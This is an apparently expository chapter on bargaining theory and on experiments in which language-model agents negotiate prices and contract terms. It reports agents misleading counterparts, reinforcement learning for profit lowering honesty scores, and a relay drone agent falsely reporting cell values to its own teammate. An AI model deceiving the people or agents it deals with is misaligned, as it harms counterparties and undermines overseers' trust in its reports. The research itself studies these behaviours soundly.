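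In screening models, the Coase conjecture implies that the two sides settle almost immediately when they can make offers in quick succession. American strikes lasted about 40 days on average, which is hard to explain if the two sides could exchange offers every day. Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, showed that long strikes are possible if there is a small delay between offers and the firm's profitability starts to decline after a certain point. For example, a firm that can sell from its inventory at first loses much more once the inventory runs out.

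Screening and signalling both imply that the union settles for less after a longer strike, because only a firm that can't pay much would hold out so long. The evidence is mixed. According to Ausubel and colleagues, McConnell found that American wages fell by 3% per 100 days of strike, while Card found no significant relationship. Researchers usually can't observe how much the firm could have paid, even afterwards, so they can't test the mechanism directly. Some negotiators reason this way. In a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and its union, one union leader says the company might convince him that its offer was final "after a month, but not after five days".

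### Language models bargaining over a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu tested nine language models on a bargaining problem with a known equilibrium. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Average demand, which only the buyer knows, is equally likely to be 80 units or 40. The best contract creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Their instructions state both sides' discount factors.

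In the equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer reveals the level of demand through the terms, and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer in the second round. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average, and the only delay comes from low-demand buyers proving that their demand is low.

The main experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. Variations on it brought the total to 9,840. The three models in each tier come from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the newest are from late 2025.

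| Tier | Agreement rate | Rounds | Surplus captured before discounting | Surplus captured after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

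Nearly all the negotiations succeeded, and most of the small loss before discounting came from agreeing on the wrong quantity. But the models took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium, and discounting removed another 21% to 34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Discounting also erased the flagship models' advantage, since they bargained the longest. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting and 50.8% after it, the lowest of the nine models.

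Little of this delay looks like the signalling in the theory. When buyers made the first offer, they asked for 77.8 units on average if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, so the seller could usually tell them apart immediately. These talks still took 2.97 rounds, almost exactly as long as when the seller went first, because the agents kept haggling over the price. Low-demand buyers took only 0.2 rounds longer than high-demand ones, compared with 0.5 in the equilibrium.

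High-demand buyers also have a reason to pose as low-demand ones. A language model classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning, and labelled an average of 13.8% of a high-demand buyer's turns as this kind of pretence. The share was lowest, at 9.2%, when the buyer was least patient, although the theory predicts the most pretence in that case.

The loss-making deals came almost entirely from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. When each model negotiated with itself, 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's were loss-making. The rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the baseline model that does reason, was 2.9%. The instructions told every agent to reject such contracts, so these are failures of arithmetic or of following an instruction. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, and in its private reasoning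 called the difference a small profit. The flagship models made no loss-making deals except when models from different companies negotiated with each other. In those talks, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

### Who gained from holding out

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max was the extreme case, with 91% going to the buyer.

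These figures don't show how a model will do against a different one. Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, but in talks between flagship models it took 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. When two companies' models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points.

Tougher sellers took longer to reach a deal. GPT-5.2 took 4.1 rounds to sell to Qwen3-Max and Gemini-3-Pro took 4.7, while Qwen3-Max sold to them in 2.2 and 2.4 rounds respectively. GPT-5.2 also took longer when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, earning $931 in 2.46 rounds, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2 in 2.03. The extra rounds seem to have shifted money between the two sides more than they revealed hidden demand. In that respect the bargaining resembles a contest of stubbornness, though the experiment can't establish that any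 model was pretending.

Messages don't explain the delay either. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the talks lasted slightly longer, at 3.15 rounds, and the agreement rate fell to 96.4%. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did shorten its negotiations.

### What patience means when a round takes seconds

The large loss from delay depends on the discount factors in the instructions, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. At 10% annual interest, a factor of 0.9 corresponds to waiting about a year between rounds, and a factor of 0.4 to waiting more than nine years. The models exchanged offers in seconds, so interest can't justify either figure.

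A discount factor could also represent a 10% chance in each round that the deal falls through, or the cost of a production line standing idle while a manager reviews each offer. Liang and Xu mention the risk of breakdown as an analogy but don't measure it. They treat the discounted results as a stress test of how much agents would lose by bargaining slowly if time were valuable.

The loss from delay depends heavily on the assumed discount factors. With both at 0.9, the models took 3.39 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and the extra rounds reduced the surplus by about 20%. The same delay would reduce it by about 2% at a factor of 0.99 and about 0.2% at 0.999. A company can probably ignore the delay if its agents settle everything in one uninterrupted exchange, but it may not be able to if a human has to approve every counteroffer.

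The calculation assumes that the models would bargain in the same way whatever the discount factor, which is only roughly true. When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. The share of the surplus captured did not change significantly, and the ranking of providers stayed the same. These models therefore do tend to bargain slowly, but the size of the resulting loss depends on the discount factor the experimenters assumed.

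The stated patience also shifted the split in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 71% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in the equilibrium. With the discount factors reversed, buyers got 40%, compared with about 13%. Patience accounts for roughly 14% of the total variation in the split. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation to it, but the four variables in their analysis, which did not include the provider, explained only about 15% of the total.

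An agent's patience is set by a number in its instructions, so a company can give it a discount factor that differs from the company's true one. Liang and Xu tested this with the other side's factor held at 0.9. When the company's true factor was also 0.9, every seller model did best on average with the true figure, but five of the nine buyer models earned more when their instructions understated their patience, by as much as $278 per negotiation for GPT-4o-mini. In Rubinstein's model, a buyer who appears less patient gets a worse deal, but these buyers gained from higher agreement rates, better terms or shorter talks, depending on the language model. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine seller models did better when given 0.9 instead.

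These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. The gains also depend on the other agent being given the altered figure as fact. If both companies could choose any number, neither agent would have much reason to believe the other's number. Liang and Xu did not test that case.

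## Using knowledge of the other side's limit

Suppose the supplier in the running example learns before the talks that the purchaser can pay up to 120. If the supplier can make one final offer, it should ask for just under 120, because a purchaser who cares only about money will take a gain of 1 over nothing. Knowing the other side's limit should therefore help a lot, but in experiments with language models, the informed side has sometimes got less than it did without that knowledge.

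### What counts as exploitation

Huang and colleagues define information asymmetry exploitation by comparing two ways of playing. Let π be how all the agents behave when agent i uses its extra knowledge, and π′ how they would behave if it had none. Exploitation occurs if

U(π) > U(π′) and W(π) < W(π′),

where U is agent i's own payoff and W is collective welfare.

Suppose the supplier and purchaser always settle at 80 without the extra knowledge and at 118 with it. The supplier gains 38 at the purchaser's expense, but their combined gain is unchanged, so the second condition is not met. Under this definition, taking nearly the whole surplus is not exploitation if every negotiation still ends in a deal.

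When the price is the only thing to settle, total gains can fall only if some talks collapse. Let a be the agreement rate and s the supplier's surplus share when it has the extra knowledge, and let a₀ and s₀ be the same figures when it does not. Both conditions hold only if

a₀s₀/s < a < a₀.

If every negotiation ends in an even split when the supplier doesn't know the buyer's limit, and knowing it raises the price to 118, any agreement rate of at least 51% counts as exploitation. If the informed supplier gets only 56% of the surplus, the agreement rate must be at least 89%. At a lower rate, the supplier has asked for so much that it has hurt itself as well as the buyer.

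Strategic bargainers should lose fewer deals when they know the other side's limit exactly. The seller who charged 50 in an earlier example lost half her trades because she had to guess each buyer's value. If she had known it, she could have charged each buyer slightly less than his value and sold to all of them. A supplier who knows only that the purchaser is desperate can still ask for more than the purchaser can pay. On this reasoning, partial knowledge is more likely than full knowledge to cause a joint loss, even though full knowledge allows a more lopsided split.

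The conclusion changes if welfare is measured differently. If W is the product of the two gains, as in the Nash solution, it falls from 1,600 at a price of 80 to 156 at a price of 118. Anyone who uses this measure should state that it counts inequality itself as a loss.

### A supplier who learns the purchaser's budget

Huang and colleagues ran their supplier-purchaser experiment with two pairs of limits. The first was the running example's cost of 40 and ceiling of 120, and the second was a cost of 70 and a ceiling of 150. With each pair, they compared a supplier that knew only its own cost with suppliers that also had a hint that the purchaser's need was urgent, confirmation that it was urgent and that the purchaser lacked alternatives, or all of this plus the purchaser's exact ceiling.

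The supplier's share peaked when it knew the ceiling.

| Cost and ceiling | Supplier's share | Price | Price at an even split | Supplier's gain over an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 120 | 0.56 | 84.80 | 80 | 4.80 |
| 70 and 150 | 0.68 | 124.40 | 110 | 14.40 |

The first of these results is close to an even split. Huang and colleagues say that the fully informed supplier opens just below the ceiling and makes only a symbolic concession. A supplier that did this would have sold at nearly 120, so one that sold at 84.80 must have conceded a great deal or opened much lower. The second result is less even, but the purchaser still kept about a third of the surplus.

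The two pairs of limits also pose the same problem, because adding 30 to both the cost and the ceiling leaves the surplus at 80 and changes nobody's possible gains. A bargainer who thought only about gains would get the same share in both. The gap between 0.56 and 0.68 therefore reflects either chance or a sensitivity to the size of the numbers, and it is twice the distance between 0.56 and an even split. The vague hint of urgency also had inconsistent effects, lowering the supplier's share slightly with one pair of limits and raising it with the other.

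With limits of 70 and 150, agreement fell to nearly zero when the supplier knew about the urgency and the lack of alternatives but not the ceiling. Huang and colleagues call this a market failure, and it fits the reasoning above about partial knowledge. But they ran each condition only three times, so chance is a serious possibility. Suppose the control group closed all three of its talks and this group closed none. Even if the supplier's knowledge made no difference, three deals and three failures would divide this cleanly between the two groups one time in ten. Huang and colleagues also note that their data do not show which of the eight groups of runs belongs to which condition, so a reader can't check the collapse against the individual runs.

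Even if the collapse was real, it does not meet the definition, because a supplier that makes no sale earns nothing and so has not benefited from its knowledge. The higher share appeared in one condition and the joint loss in another. Three runs would also rarely be enough to detect both together, since they can produce agreement rates of only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If uninformed suppliers always reached an even split, an informed supplier with a share of 0.68 would need an agreement rate of at least 74% but below 100% to show both effects, which three runs cannot produce.

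The supplier that knew the ceiling also knew about the urgency and the lack of alternatives, so the result does not isolate the effect of knowing the limit. The index covers only prices below the ceiling, so it leaves out a sale at exactly 120, where the supplier would have taken the entire gain from the deal.

### When the informed side gets less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a larger experiment and found the opposite. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap groceries, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The experimenters varied who knew the other side's limit: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that did not know the limit was given the range it came from. Each model completed 320 negotiations, 80 per condition.

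The agents reached agreement in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations in every condition, so there was little joint loss. But the side that knew more got the smaller share. A seller that alone knew the other side's limit got 28% to 42% of the surplus, depending on the model, and a buyer with the same advantage got 32% to 37%. Averaged over the five models, the seller's share was 52% when neither side knew the other's limit and 34% when only the seller did. In the running example, that difference would lower the price from about 82 to about 68.

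Miceli-Barone and colleagues had expected the informed side to capture most of the surplus, as theory predicts when that side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They attribute the reversal to anchoring, the tendency for a final number to end up closer to one mentioned early on. In their account, the uninformed agent opens with an extreme price and the informed agent concedes towards it.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each agent opens at the most favourable price it thinks the other might accept, and both then concede at the same speed until they meet halfway. A rice seller's limit averages $1.65 and a buyer's $2.55. A seller that knows the buyer's limit opens at $2.55. A buyer that knows only that the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 opens at $1.20. They meet at about $1.88, which gives the seller a quarter of the surplus. The same rule roughly matches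 the results in the other conditions.

| Who knows the other's limit | Seller opens at | Buyer opens at | Seller's share under this rule | Seller's actual share, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.55 | $1.65 | 50% | 46% |
| Only the seller | $2.55 | $1.20 | 25% | 34% |
| Only the buyer | $3.00 | $1.65 | 75% | 65% |
| Neither | $3.00 | $1.20 | 50% | 52% |

The actual shares cover all ten groceries, but the rule gives the same percentages for each one because the experimenters built every price range the same way. The published tables do not include opening prices, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

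In one published negotiation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 bargained over a loaf of bread without knowing each other's limits. The seller could go as low as $1.32 and the buyer as high as $2.64. In its private reasoning, the seller planned to open near the top of the buyer's possible range, and it asked for $3.20. The buyer opened at $1.50. They settled at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. If the seller had known the buyer's limit, it might have thought $3.20 pointless and started lower.

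In theory, an informed seller can still end up with a low share in this game. Both agents name a price at the same time, so neither can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. If each expects the other to name $1.90 in the last round, and both can profit at that price, neither gains by naming a different one. The same is true of many other prices.

It is harder to explain why the models did better when they knew less. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer's instructions did not say what the seller knew. The seller could therefore have ignored the buyer's limit and bargained as it did when neither side knew the other's. Apart from small changes in the instructions, the buyer would have had little reason to react differently. The seller instead adjusted its offers to the buyer's true limit, and seems to have given up the advantage of a high opening offer.

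### Misleading claims that did not move the price

Informed agents also tried to mislead the other side. GPT-5.2 read each transcript, knowing both sides' limits, and scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 means a misleading claim that is technically true, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. Informed agents' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26.

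The judge also rated the uninformed agents' credulity on a scale where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Their scores ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, compared with mostly below 2 when neither side knew the other's limit.

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results, the uninformed side took the larger share even though its agents were misled and fairly trusting. This contradicts their statement at one point that deception and credulity together push the price against that side. Their conclusion fits the data better. They conclude that the misleading claims weren't credible enough to shift the price, while an extreme opening offer made no claim that the other side could question. An agent can leave a misleading claim unchallenged and still refuse to raise its bid. Economists call such unverifiable claims cheap talk.

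True claims could also have little effect. In a sale of bananas between two copies of GPT-5.2, the seller truthfully said that its minimum was $1.20. The buyer offered $1.40 in the same round. After reading the seller's message, the buyer raised its offer to $1.55 in the next round, just as the seller came down to the same price.

These scores may be unreliable because GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the models under test, and the experimenters report no comparison with human judges. The scale also penalizes ordinary haggling. A seller who calls a price "a bit tight" but could go lower loses points for misleading the buyer. The scores are more useful for comparing agents than for measuring how dishonest any of them is.

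### What training for profit changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if it reached no deal. In some runs they trained only the buyer or only the seller. The trained agent bargained with an untrained copy of the model and knew that copy's limit. They repeated each run with two training methods, GRPO and CISPO.

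Training made both buyers and sellers much tougher. When a trained buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller did not know the buyer's, prices fell by about 45% of the surplus compared with the untrained model. When a trained seller had the same advantage, prices rose by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The tougher CISPO seller's agreement rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller, and its average payoff improved less.

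This result does not establish exploitation as Huang and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a comparison between agents with and without an informational advantage. The comparison here is between trained and untrained agents that had the same information. The result resembles exploitation in that the informed seller gained while total gains fell, since every failed negotiation lost a surplus that a deal would have produced.

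Comparing the conditions gives a better idea of whether the agents had learned to use their knowledge. Trained sellers raised prices by about as much when they did not know the buyer's limit as when they did, which suggests a general habit of asking for more. Trained buyers, by contrast, cut the price by 29% to 46% of the surplus when they knew the seller's limit, and by only 12% to 21% when they did not. This may be the best evidence in the experiment that a model can learn to profit from such knowledge. However, the largest cuts came in the condition used for training, where untrained buyers may also have had more room to improve.

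Training also lowered the honesty scores. The trained buyer's score fell by about 0.35 points when only it knew the other side's limit, and the trained seller's fell by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. Nothing in the reward concerned deception, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that pursuing profit is enough to produce dishonesty.

It's less clear that the agents learned to lie in words. In one published example, the untrained and trained models both sent bland messages about finding a fair price for a bag of salt, but the untrained seller asked for $5.50, while the trained one asked for $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. That buyer settled at $6.50, at a loss. The judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty, although its published opening message contains no statement about its limit. The honesty score may therefore reflect greedy offers as well as false claims. The untrained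 seller's score also fell by about 0.1 in two conditions when it faced a buyer trained with CISPO, which suggests that the other side's behaviour affects the score.

In another set of runs, one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. Prices moved away from the middle towards the seller in most conditions, so the two sides' aggression did not cancel out. The pair also closed fewer deals. For example, when only the buyer knew the other's limit, the CISPO version realised 83% of the available surplus, down from 90% before training. The buyer lost more than the seller gained, despite being the informed side.

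### Knowing what the other side cares about

When a negotiation covers several terms, each side can also use what it knows about the other to find trades in which both give way on what they care about less. A car seller who learns that the buyer mainly wants quick delivery might promise it in return for a higher price, and both could be better off.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make such trades. A buyer and a seller, both played by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. Each agent received random weights for the importance of each term. Informed agents also received a list of the other side's priorities, grouped as critical, important or flexible. The list left out the other side's exact weights and its limit.

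They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the outcomes from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract). The scores below are averages over the negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Who has the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
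| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the list helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain. When the test was repeated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016, a loss well within the noise.

In Qwen3-235B's deals, the combined score was higher when the seller was informed. If failed talks count as zero, however, it falls from about 0.95 with neither side informed to 0.87 with an informed seller. The seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's hardly changes. This would be a joint loss without exploitation, since the informed side did worse. But the loss depends on the rise in failed talks from 13% to 22%, which may be chance. A second run with neither side informed had only 5% failures, and DeepSeek-R1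 failed about as often with an informed seller as without one.

### From correct beliefs to poor offers

The models did interpret the list correctly. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other's preferences from its written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of an informed buyer's recorded beliefs correctly identified one of the seller's five highest priorities and its direction. The seller's accuracy rose more slowly. In one example, the buyer correctly listed the seller's top three priorities before either side had made an offer, and noted which terms it could push on.

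Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each new offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted, to see how agents used these beliefs. They also checked whether the offer improved the terms that mattered most to the agent making it. In a good trade, an offer would do both. But agents that gave something up usually got nothing in return, and the informed side tended to get the least for its concessions.

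This measure makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Buyers and sellers have opposite interests on price, so a seller that cuts its price always scores a loss on that term. Even skilled negotiators sometimes concede in one round and get something in return in the next. It would help to know how experienced people score on the same task.

However, the contracts themselves support the same conclusion. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the car model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price; the average difference was less than $1,000. Yet those features, together with the warranty and service package, made up more than half of what buyers cared about, compared with only 17% for price.

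Anchoring seems to matter here too. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about the price. The experimenters did not assign opening prices at random, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the opening price caused the final one. The software may also have contributed, because when a counteroffer left out a term, the program copied that term from the other side's last offer. A price therefore stayed in place until someone changed it.

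Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making both agents fill in a trade plan before each offer, stating what they would give up, what they would demand in return, and the resulting package. For informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. One published exchange suggests that this happened because agents made proposals that were sensible on their own but undid each other. The buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

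The priority lists did make the deals more efficient. When both sides had them, contracts came closer to the point where neither could gain without the other losing. Informed agents were instructed to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and to offer just enough for it to accept, but the models used the information to accommodate each other. This helped the pair more reliably than it helped the informed agent.

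### What could explain the conflict

The three experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict one another.

| | Huang and colleagues | Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Cosentino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms to settle | Price | Price | Ten terms of a car sale |
| What the best-informed side knows | Urgency, lack of alternatives and exact limit | Exact limit | Ranked priorities |
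| Who speaks first | Supplier | Both at once | Buyer, in the published examples |
| How a deal closes | Both name the same price | Bid reaches ask, and they trade at the midpoint | One side accepts the other's terms |
| Talks per condition | 3 | 80 for each model | 100 for each model |
| Result for an informed seller | 56% and 68% of the surplus | 28% to 42% of the surplus | Slightly lower score |

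If opening offers matter as much as they seem to, the order of offers could partly explain why these findings conflict. In Huang and colleagues' study, the informed supplier set the first price, so it could use its knowledge of the purchaser's ceiling to set a high one. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, the informed seller faced a low bid from the buyer as it made its own first offer. But Huang and colleagues' supplier also went first in the control condition, so going first cannot by itself explain why its share was highest when it knew the ceiling.

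The uninformed side's instructions may matter more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told the uninformed side the range of the other side's possible limits, which gave it an extreme but reasonable number to open with. Huang and colleagues' purchaser knew its own ceiling, but they mention no range for the supplier's cost. Without a range, a purchaser has less to base its first bid on and may respond to the supplier's price instead.

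The rule for closing a deal is a less likely explanation. Trading at the midpoint rewards buyers for bidding low and sellers for asking high, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with alternating offers.

The prompts also framed the information differently. Huang and colleagues presented the ceiling as reliable intelligence about a purchaser in trouble, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues only stated the number. A model may bargain harder when its instructions describe the other side as vulnerable. Cosentino and colleagues explicitly advised their sellers to use the information as leverage, but this did not help, so forceful wording is probably not enough, at least when the information is about priorities. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues as finding that models do exploit private information when bargaining over price alone.

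A test could settle the matter by using one model and one pair of limits, and changing one thing at a time. Half the sellers would be told the buyer's ceiling, with no story about urgency. The experimenters would set the seller's first price at 90 in some talks and 118 in others, regardless of what the seller knew. If the final price rose with the opening price and the seller's knowledge made no difference, anchoring would be the better explanation. If informed sellers earned more than uninformed ones from the same opening price, the models could use the knowledge, and those in the grocery experiment probably earned less than they could have because they opened too low. Repeating the test with and without a range in the buyer's instructions, and with each side speaking first, would check the other explanations.

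Such a test would also need enough talks to measure how many fail. Detecting a fall in the agreement rate from 98% to 88% takes about 100 talks per condition. An experiment with fewer talks could easily miss the joint loss that distinguishes exploitation from hard bargaining.

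## Withholding, lying and proof

In the grocery negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, informed agents often misled the other side, but their claims did little to move the price. A buyer has good reason to ignore a claim if he can't check it and the seller would make it whether or not it was true. Sellers can also say nothing, mislead without lying, or offer proof. Take a woman selling a used car whose gearbox has begun to slip:

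- Silence: "It's $6,000, and you can drive it home today."
- Misleading truth: "It passed its inspection in March." (The trouble began in April.)
- False statement: "The gearbox has never given me any trouble."
- Verifiable disclosure: "Here is yesterday's garage report on the gearbox, and you can ring them to check it."

Claims about price limits rarely come with proof. Bergemann and colleagues give two example transcripts about a used laptop. In one, a seller who would accept $900 answers an offer of $950 with "I can't go that low", and later sells for $1,050. In the other, the seller truthfully writes that she can't go below $1,100, and the buyer, whose limit is $850, rightly gives up. A buyer couldn't tell from the wording which seller is bluffing.

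### How much cheap talk can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an unverifiable message can reveal. In their model, one party knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other party then acts. The message itself doesn't affect either party's payoff.

For example, suppose a supplier knows how many spare parts a factory needs, while the factory knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The factory wants to order exactly what it needs, but the supplier wants it to order 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual order and the one it prefers. If the factory believed the supplier's exact figures, the supplier would overstate the need by 10. If the factory then subtracted 10 to compensate, the supplier would overstate it by 20.

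A vaguer message can still be honest. The supplier says "small" if the need is below 30 and "large" if it is above, and the factory orders 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A supplier who knows the need is exactly 30 would like an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The supplier prefers the order of 15 if the need is lower and 65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

The more the two sides' interests differ, the less they can communicate. If the supplier wants only 1 extra part, up to seven different messages can carry meaning. With 5 extra parts, at most three can, and with 25 or more the factory learns nothing.

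Haggling over a price is one of the hardest settings in which to make a believable claim. If claiming a cost of 90 earned a seller more than claiming 40, every seller would claim 90, and buyers would ignore the claim. Talk can convey a little more if claiming a high cost also risks losing the sale, because a seller whose cost really is high loses less when the buyer walks away.

*Dynamic Information Design* (2020) contrasts cheap talk, in which the sender chooses a message after seeing the private information, with information design, in which the sender commits beforehand to what it will reveal. A manufacturer makes this kind of commitment when it lets an independent laboratory publish every test result.

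### When silence gives the secret away

A seller who holds evidence that nobody can forge may be unable to profit from hiding it, as Grossman showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

In a simple example, a machine is equally likely to be worth 30, 50 or 100 to any buyer. The seller has a test certificate that she can show or hide. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect the machine to be worth.

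1. If every seller hid her certificate, buyers would pay the average, 60. The seller of a machine worth 100 therefore shows hers and gets 100.
2. Buyers now infer that a machine without a certificate is worth 30 or 50, and pay 40. The seller of a machine worth 50 does better by showing her certificate too.
3. Only sellers of machines worth 30 still have no reason to show a certificate, so buyers pay 30 when they don't see one.

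This process, called unravelling, reveals every machine's quality even if no law requires disclosure. It stops early if proof is expensive. If showing the certificate costs 25, the seller of the best machine still gains by showing it, but the seller of the middling machine would keep only 25, which is less than the worst machine sells for. She therefore doesn't show her certificate, and buyers pay 40 for a machine without one.

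Unravelling also fails if buyers aren't sure that the seller has any evidence. If half of the machines were never tested, a seller who shows no certificate may not have one. Buyers then pay 52 for a machine without a certificate, so sellers with certificates for 30 or 50 do better by hiding them. Sellers of untested machines lose out, because they get 52 for machines worth 60 on average.

Price limits cause a further difficulty, because a party that proves its limit may lose its whole gain from the deal. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 names one price to a buyer whose ceiling is 60, 90 or 120, with equal probability. Her best price is 90, which earns her 33.3 on average. A buyer with a ceiling of 60 could prove it with a signed budget, but she would then charge him 60 and he would gain nothing. A buyer who proved a ceiling of 120 would lose the 30 he gains by staying silent. If nobody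 offers proof, the two sides miss a deal worth 20 whenever the ceiling is 60.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that when the informed party doesn't want the other side to know everything, that party's possible payoffs are almost the same as if it could commit in advance to what it would reveal. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a party with evidence can do as well as it could with such a commitment.

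But *From Design to Disclosure* also finds that having evidence can leave the informed party worse off than having none. In the example, the seller might take silence as a sign that the ceiling is 120, and charge 120. Buyers with lower ceilings would then have to prove them to get a deal, and no buyer would gain anything.

### A relay that lied to its own partner

Huang and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent would pass information honestly to a teammate. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent target cells and their true values to one drone, the relay, which saw the whole map. The relay passed the targets on to its teammate, which had no other information. The teammate chose a cell, and the relay then chose from the rest. Each drone's main goal was to maximise the team's score, and its secondary goal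 was to maximise its own.

Across eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 reported values (56.25%) were false. The relay misreported values in every run, at rates from 37.5% to 75%. Most often, it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In one run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, every round had one target of each value. In the first round, the relay reported the cell worth 2 as 0 and the cell worth 1 as 2. The partner took the supposed 2 and scored 1, leaving the real 2 for the relay. The team scored 3, the same as if the relay had told the truth and each drone had taken the best cell left, so the lie only moved a point from the partner to the relay. A relay that swapped the two best values in every round would misreport exactly half of the values, close to the average across the eight runs.

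The task was cooperative, but it gave the relay a reason to lie. The personal reward came second to the team's score, but the relay could often increase that reward without lowering the score. An agent that pursued both goals perfectly and had no objection to lying would have done the same. All eight runs used the same two goals, so we can't tell from them how often the relay would have misreported without the personal reward. Huang and colleagues also counted every wrong value as misreporting, which would include honest mistakes.

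Some of the lies were riskier than a swap. In the last round of the published run, the relay reported a cell worth −1 as a 1. If its partner had become suspicious and chosen the cell that looked second best, it would have picked the −1 cell and the team would have lost a point. The coordinator knew the true values, but it heard from the partner only through the relay. Sending the coordinator a copy of the relay's messages would have let it spot every false value.

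### Training that scores offers but not words

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain under the tournament's rules, with binding offers and free messages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1. Each model played every scenario eight times, and the training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that scored above the average for those eight.

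The model could score up to one point for its share of the surplus, and up to half a point each for valid commands, commands that ran without errors, and consistent offers. The table shows results against GPT-4.1 in talks where a deal could benefit both sides.

| Model and role | Surplus share, untrained | Surplus share after imitation | Surplus share after both stages | Deal rate, untrained | Deal rate after imitation | Deal rate after both stages |
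|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22% | 41% | 20% | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| 8B seller | 33% | 61% | 32% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| 14B buyer | 23% | 45% | 22% | 97% | 72% | 96% |
| 14B seller | 39% | 58% | 40% | 97% | 49% | 99% |

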